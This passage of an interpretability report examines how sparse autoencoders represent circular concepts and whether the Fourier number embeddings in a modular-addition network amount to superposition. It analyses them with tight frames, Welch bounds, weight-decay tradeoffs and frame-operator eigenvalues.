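The clustering method of Engels and colleagues works only if sparse autoencoders represent a circle in a recognisable way. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues tested this for circles and other curved shapes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). In the ideal case, called capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the shape's subspace and reconstructs every point on it. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the shape and are rarely active together. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap,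 and no small group is enough to reconstruct the shape.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and none achieved capture. They classify the result as dilution because adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. Individual latents mostly responded to one part of a shape, such as a single weekday. Among the latents that responded to calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others responded to the decade.

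Someone who looked at these latents one by one would see a detector for Monday and a detector for Tuesday, with no sign of a circle. Recovering the circle requires knowing which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for weekdays, colours and temperatures and tested whether different measures could sort them into the right groups. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed. Two measures based on which latents are active together worked best. One is the probability that a latent is active when another one is. The other also links latents that tend not to be active together, which may be true of detectors for different weekdays.

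The test is hard for cosine similarity because it uses only three latents per shape. Three directions spread evenly around a circle have pairwise cosines of −0.5, while neighbours among seven have cosines of 0.62, which is above the threshold of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral. Their method can therefore find a circle if the autoencoder has learned enough directions around it.

Sparse autoencoders can't show whether the ring is continuous. Seven separate clusters would produce a latent for each weekday, but so could a continuous ring that the autoencoder divides into seven pieces.

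## Is a Fourier embedding a form of superposition?

Nanda and colleagues' addition network represents its 113 numbers with five circles, which take up only ten dimensions, so the numbers' vectors have to overlap, as vectors do in superposition. But a shortage of dimensions, the usual cause of superposition, doesn't explain this overlap, because the network has 128 dimensions, enough to give each number its own.

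### How much do tokens on circles overlap?

Suppose p tokens, with p odd, lie on K circles of equal size. The circles are at right angles to each other and have different frequencies k, chosen from 1 to (p − 1)/2. Each circle takes up two dimensions, so the total is m = 2K. If every token vector has length 1, the overlap of tokens a and b is the average of the cosines of the angles between them on the K circles:

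e(a) · e(b) = (1/K) Σₖ cos(2πk(a − b)/p)

McCracken and colleagues model the network's output with almost the same sum. In their model, the score for answer c is K times the overlap between the token for c and the token for the correct answer, a + b. So a wrong answer scores higher the more its token overlaps with the correct answer's token.

Deriving the mean squared overlap takes three steps. This derivation isn't from any of the papers on number embeddings, though the general result is known in frame theory.

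1. Square the overlap and add it up over all p values of a − b, including zero. Products of two different frequencies cancel, and each squared cosine adds up to p/2, so the total is p/(2K).
2. Subtract 1, which is the squared overlap of a token with itself.
3. Divide by the number of other tokens, p − 1.

The result is

(p/(2K) − 1) / (p − 1) = (p − m) / (m(p − 1))

This equals the Welch bound, the lowest possible mean squared overlap for p vectors in m dimensions. The tokens therefore form a tight frame, of the kind called harmonic, whichever frequencies the network uses. According to *Incoherent filter banks* (2026), such a frame has a real-valued form only if its frequencies come in opposite pairs, k and −k. The cosine and sine of each circle provide such a pair.

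For 113 tokens on five circles, the mean squared overlap is 0.092, so the root mean square overlap is about 0.30. For random vectors in ten dimensions it would be 0.32, so reaching the bound exactly lowers the overlap only slightly.

Individual overlaps can be much larger. With the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues, numbers 16 apart have an overlap of 0.52, and numbers 12 apart have an overlap of −0.75. *Group Frames with Few Distinct Inner Products and Low Coherence* (2015) states that the overlaps are all equal in size exactly when the frequencies form a difference set, which means that every nonzero remainder occurs equally often as a difference between two of them. Five circles use ten frequencies, counting k and −k separately. Ten frequencies have only 90 ordered differences, too few for each of the 112 nonzero remainders to occur even once, so no choice of five circles can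 make the overlaps equal in size.

The circles must also be equal in size for the embedding to reach the Welch bound. When twelve tokens lie on one circle of radius 1 and another of radius ½, as in the earlier example, the mean squared overlap between the tokens' directions is 0.28, compared with a bound of 0.18.

### The pentagon as a Fourier embedding

With p = 5 and a single frequency, the tokens form the same pentagon that the toy model learns for five features. When the second frequency is added, each pair of tokens is 72 degrees apart on one circle and 144 degrees apart on the other, so every pair has an overlap of (0.309 − 0.809)/2 = −0.25. The five tokens are therefore equally far apart and form a regular simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of a regular tetrahedron.

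| | One circle | Two circles |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 2 | 4 |
| Overlap of neighbours | 0.309 | −0.25 |
| Overlap of tokens two apart | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| Mean squared overlap | 0.375 | 0.0625 |
| Tokens that can be active together | 1 | 4 |

The last row applies a test from Ivanitskiy and colleagues of whether the toy model can always identify k active features when each feature is either on or off. The test requires that, for every feature, the sum of its k largest positive overlaps and the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps be less than the feature's squared length. The pentagon passes for k = 1, with a total of 0.309, but fails for k = 2, with a total of 1.43. The simplex has no positive overlaps, so it still passes for k = 4, with a total of 0.75.

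In the same way, 113 tokens on all 56 possible circles would form a simplex in 112 dimensions, and every overlap would be −1/112.

### Why use ten dimensions out of 128?

Shi and colleagues define superposition by two conditions, that the features' directions overlap and that a decoder of a specified type can recover each feature. If each token counts as a feature, tokens on the five circles meet both conditions. Only one token is active at a time in the embedding table, so false readings are at most 0.52, and a bias and a ReLU can remove them. A linear decoder would explain about 9% of each token's variance, because it can use only ten of the 112 directions in which the choice of token varies.

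Their measures of superposition also show why the width of the network matters. One measure, the number of recoverable features per dimension, is 11.3 if we count only the ten dimensions of the circles, but 0.88 if we count all 128. Another compares the reconstruction with the best one possible without overlaps at the same width. With 128 dimensions, every token could have its own direction and the reconstruction would be perfect, so overlap can't improve on it.

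Weight decay better explains why the tokens share so few dimensions, as the earlier comparison of frequencies suggested. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, trained a network on addition modulo 97. Its embeddings and output vectors each formed a single circle. They compared the circle with a 96-dimensional simplex, which separates the answers better. In their example, the simplex lowers the loss by about 0.24 nats, but its weight penalty is 96.5, compared with 13.9 for the circle. The circle therefore has the lower total loss, including the weight penalty, when the weight decay coefficient is above about 0.003.

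The scores in that example are too small for a well-trained network. Both arrangements would have a loss above 3.5 nats, compared with 4.57 for guessing. The example also compares only the two extremes, because the simplex consists of all 48 possible circles. The table below extends the calculation to p = 113, sets the scores to ten times the overlaps and adds the five key frequencies. These figures were calculated for this report and do not come from Tan and colleagues.

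| Circles | Dimensions | Loss (nats) | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 2.67 | 15.0 |
| The five key frequencies | 10 | 0.07 | 33.6 |
| All 56 | 112 | 0.005 | 112.5 |

The penalty is the weight decay coefficient times √(2Kp). When the coefficient is between about 0.001 and 0.14, the five circles have the lowest total loss of the three. The exact range depends on the scale of the scores.

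### Tokens, waves or circles?

Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what we count as its features. The same is true of superposition:

| What counts as a feature | Number of features | Dimensions they span | Do they overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 113 | 10 | Yes |
| Waves (a cosine and a sine per frequency) | 10 | 10 | No |
| Circles | 5 | 10 | No |

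So the tokens are in superposition within the ten dimensions, but the waves and the circles aren't. This assumes that the circles lie in planes at right angles to each other, rather than sharing one plane as in the earlier two-dimensional example. Rangamani's recurrent network used two dimensions per frequency, so each circle could have its own plane.

The waves also lack the sparsity that makes superposition worthwhile in the toy model. When p is odd, the cosine at any of these frequencies is never exactly zero, and the sine is zero only for the number 0. Nearly every token therefore has a nonzero value for all ten waves, and features that are always active don't overlap in the toy model.

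The way the network adds numbers also makes more sense if the circles are the features. A network with constant attention receives only the sum of the two embeddings. For 0 + 12, with the five key frequencies, the dot product of this sum with the vector for 0 is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and so is the dot product with the vector for 12. But the dot product with the vector for 6 is 0.49, so someone trying to read off the two inputs would pick out a number that isn't in the question.

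This doesn't cause errors in the addition, because 6 + 6 and 0 + 12 have the same answer, and doubling the angle gives 12 in both cases. The apparent interference between tokens is a step in the calculation on the circles.

A language model has far more to represent than numbers, so its number circles could be in superposition with unrelated features even if the circles are at right angles to each other.

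### Why full capacity leads to tight frames

Tight frames also appear in the toy autoencoder, and *Spectral Superposition*, a February 2026 paper by Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, explains why. Its main tool is the frame operator, F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature vectors. For any unit vector v, vᵀFv is the sum of the squared dot products between v and the features, so it measures how crowded the direction of v is. In a tight frame, this sum is the same for every direction.

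The eigenvalues of F give the crowding along a set of perpendicular directions. For tokens on circles, they equal the values of the power spectrum. In the earlier example with twelve tokens, the eigenvalue is 6 for each dimension of the large circle and 1.5 for each dimension of the small one.

The proof uses the share of a dimension that each feature receives, the quantity that Elhage and colleagues call its dimensionality. Ivanov and colleagues rewrite it as

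Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / (average of λ)

where λ is the eigenvalue, averaged over the directions that make up feature i. The most the share can be is

ℓᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² × (average of 1/λ)

These limits add up to the number of dimensions the features span. A feature reaches its limit only if all its directions have the same eigenvalue. For example, if a feature is split evenly between directions with eigenvalues 1 and 3, the average of λ is 2 and the average of 1/λ is ⅔. The feature then gets ½ for each unit of squared length, a quarter less than its limit of ⅔.

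If the network uses its full capacity, the shares add up to m and every feature must reach its limit. Each feature then lies entirely in directions with a single eigenvalue. Features with different eigenvalues are at right angles, and those that share an eigenvalue form a tight frame. This explains the separate pairs, triangles and pentagons in the toy model.

When the formula is applied to number embeddings, each of the 113 tokens on five circles of equal radius gets a share of 10/113. The shares add up to 10, the full capacity of those ten dimensions. If the radii are unequal, the total is less than the full capacity. In the example with twelve tokens on circles of radius 1 and ½, the shares add up to 2.94 instead of 4.

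The theorem assumes full capacity but doesn't prove that training leads to it. The evidence for that assumption comes from 3,200 training runs of toy autoencoders with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. The total capacity was close to m throughout, with a slight shortfall when the features were very sparse. Ivanov and colleagues also prove that a small shortfall can affect only a small part of the network. If 1% of the capacity is unused, features that lose at least a fifth of their maximum share can account for at most 5% of the total capacity.

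They then argue that these arrangements are stable. When features are equally sparse and the arrangement is symmetric enough, gradient descent doesn't move them between the subspaces. This shows that such an arrangement can stay in place, but not that training will reach it or return to it after a disturbance. Being a tight frame also doesn't determine an arrangement's exact shape. Eight features in three dimensions can form a tight frame as either a cube or a square antiprism, but the toy models learn the antiprism.

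The theorem can't explain why the addition network uses so few dimensions, because the network doesn't meet the theorem's main condition. The tokens on the five circles fill the dimensions they use, but their total share is only 10 of the 128 available.

### Sharing to save space or to show a relationship

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons for features to share dimensions. In incidental interference, unrelated features share dimensions to save space. They give the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which rarely appear in the same text. In structural interference, features share dimensions because they are related. For example, a model might reflect the rules of two games by placing rock, paper and scissors in a triangle on one plane, and heads and tails at opposite ends of a line at right angles to it.

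By this definition, the overlap between numbers in the addition network is structural. The network has enough dimensions to represent the numbers without overlap, and it uses their positions on the circles to add.

We can't distinguish the two kinds by the frame operator alone, however, because it doesn't depend on which feature has which vector. If we randomly reassigned the 113 number vectors to different numbers, F and the mean squared overlap would stay the same, but the network would no longer add correctly. Ivanov and colleagues regard this independence from labels as an advantage, since the features of a real model don't come in any known order. We do know the order of numbers, so we can detect the reassignment with a power spectrum.

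### Is the resemblance only a result of symmetry?

A sceptic could say that symmetry explains everything the two cases have in common. If the overlap of two tokens depends only on how far apart they are, the embeddings must consist of waves, as Karkada and colleagues showed for the months of the year. Both modular addition and the pentagon have this symmetry, so finding waves in both wouldn't show that the waves have the same cause.

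This is a good objection to treating waves as evidence of superposition, but symmetry doesn't explain the tight frames. The Fourier embedding is tight because its circles are equal in size. The twelve tokens on unequal circles have the same symmetry but don't form a tight frame. A set of vectors can also be tight without this kind of symmetry. A triangle and a pentagon in the same plane form a tight frame of eight unit vectors, even though no rotation or reflection of the whole set moves a corner of the triangle onto a corner of the pentagon.

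Symmetry also has different effects in the two cases. In the toy model, five equally important, independent features have no natural order, so all 12 distinct orders around the ring work equally well. With five dimensions, the features can all be at right angles, so the ring is no longer necessary.

For addition modulo 5, only two of those 12 orders allow a network to add numbers by adding their angles: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (frequency 1) and 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 (frequency 2). In this case, the reason for the ring remains even with more dimensions, because the network still needs the angles.
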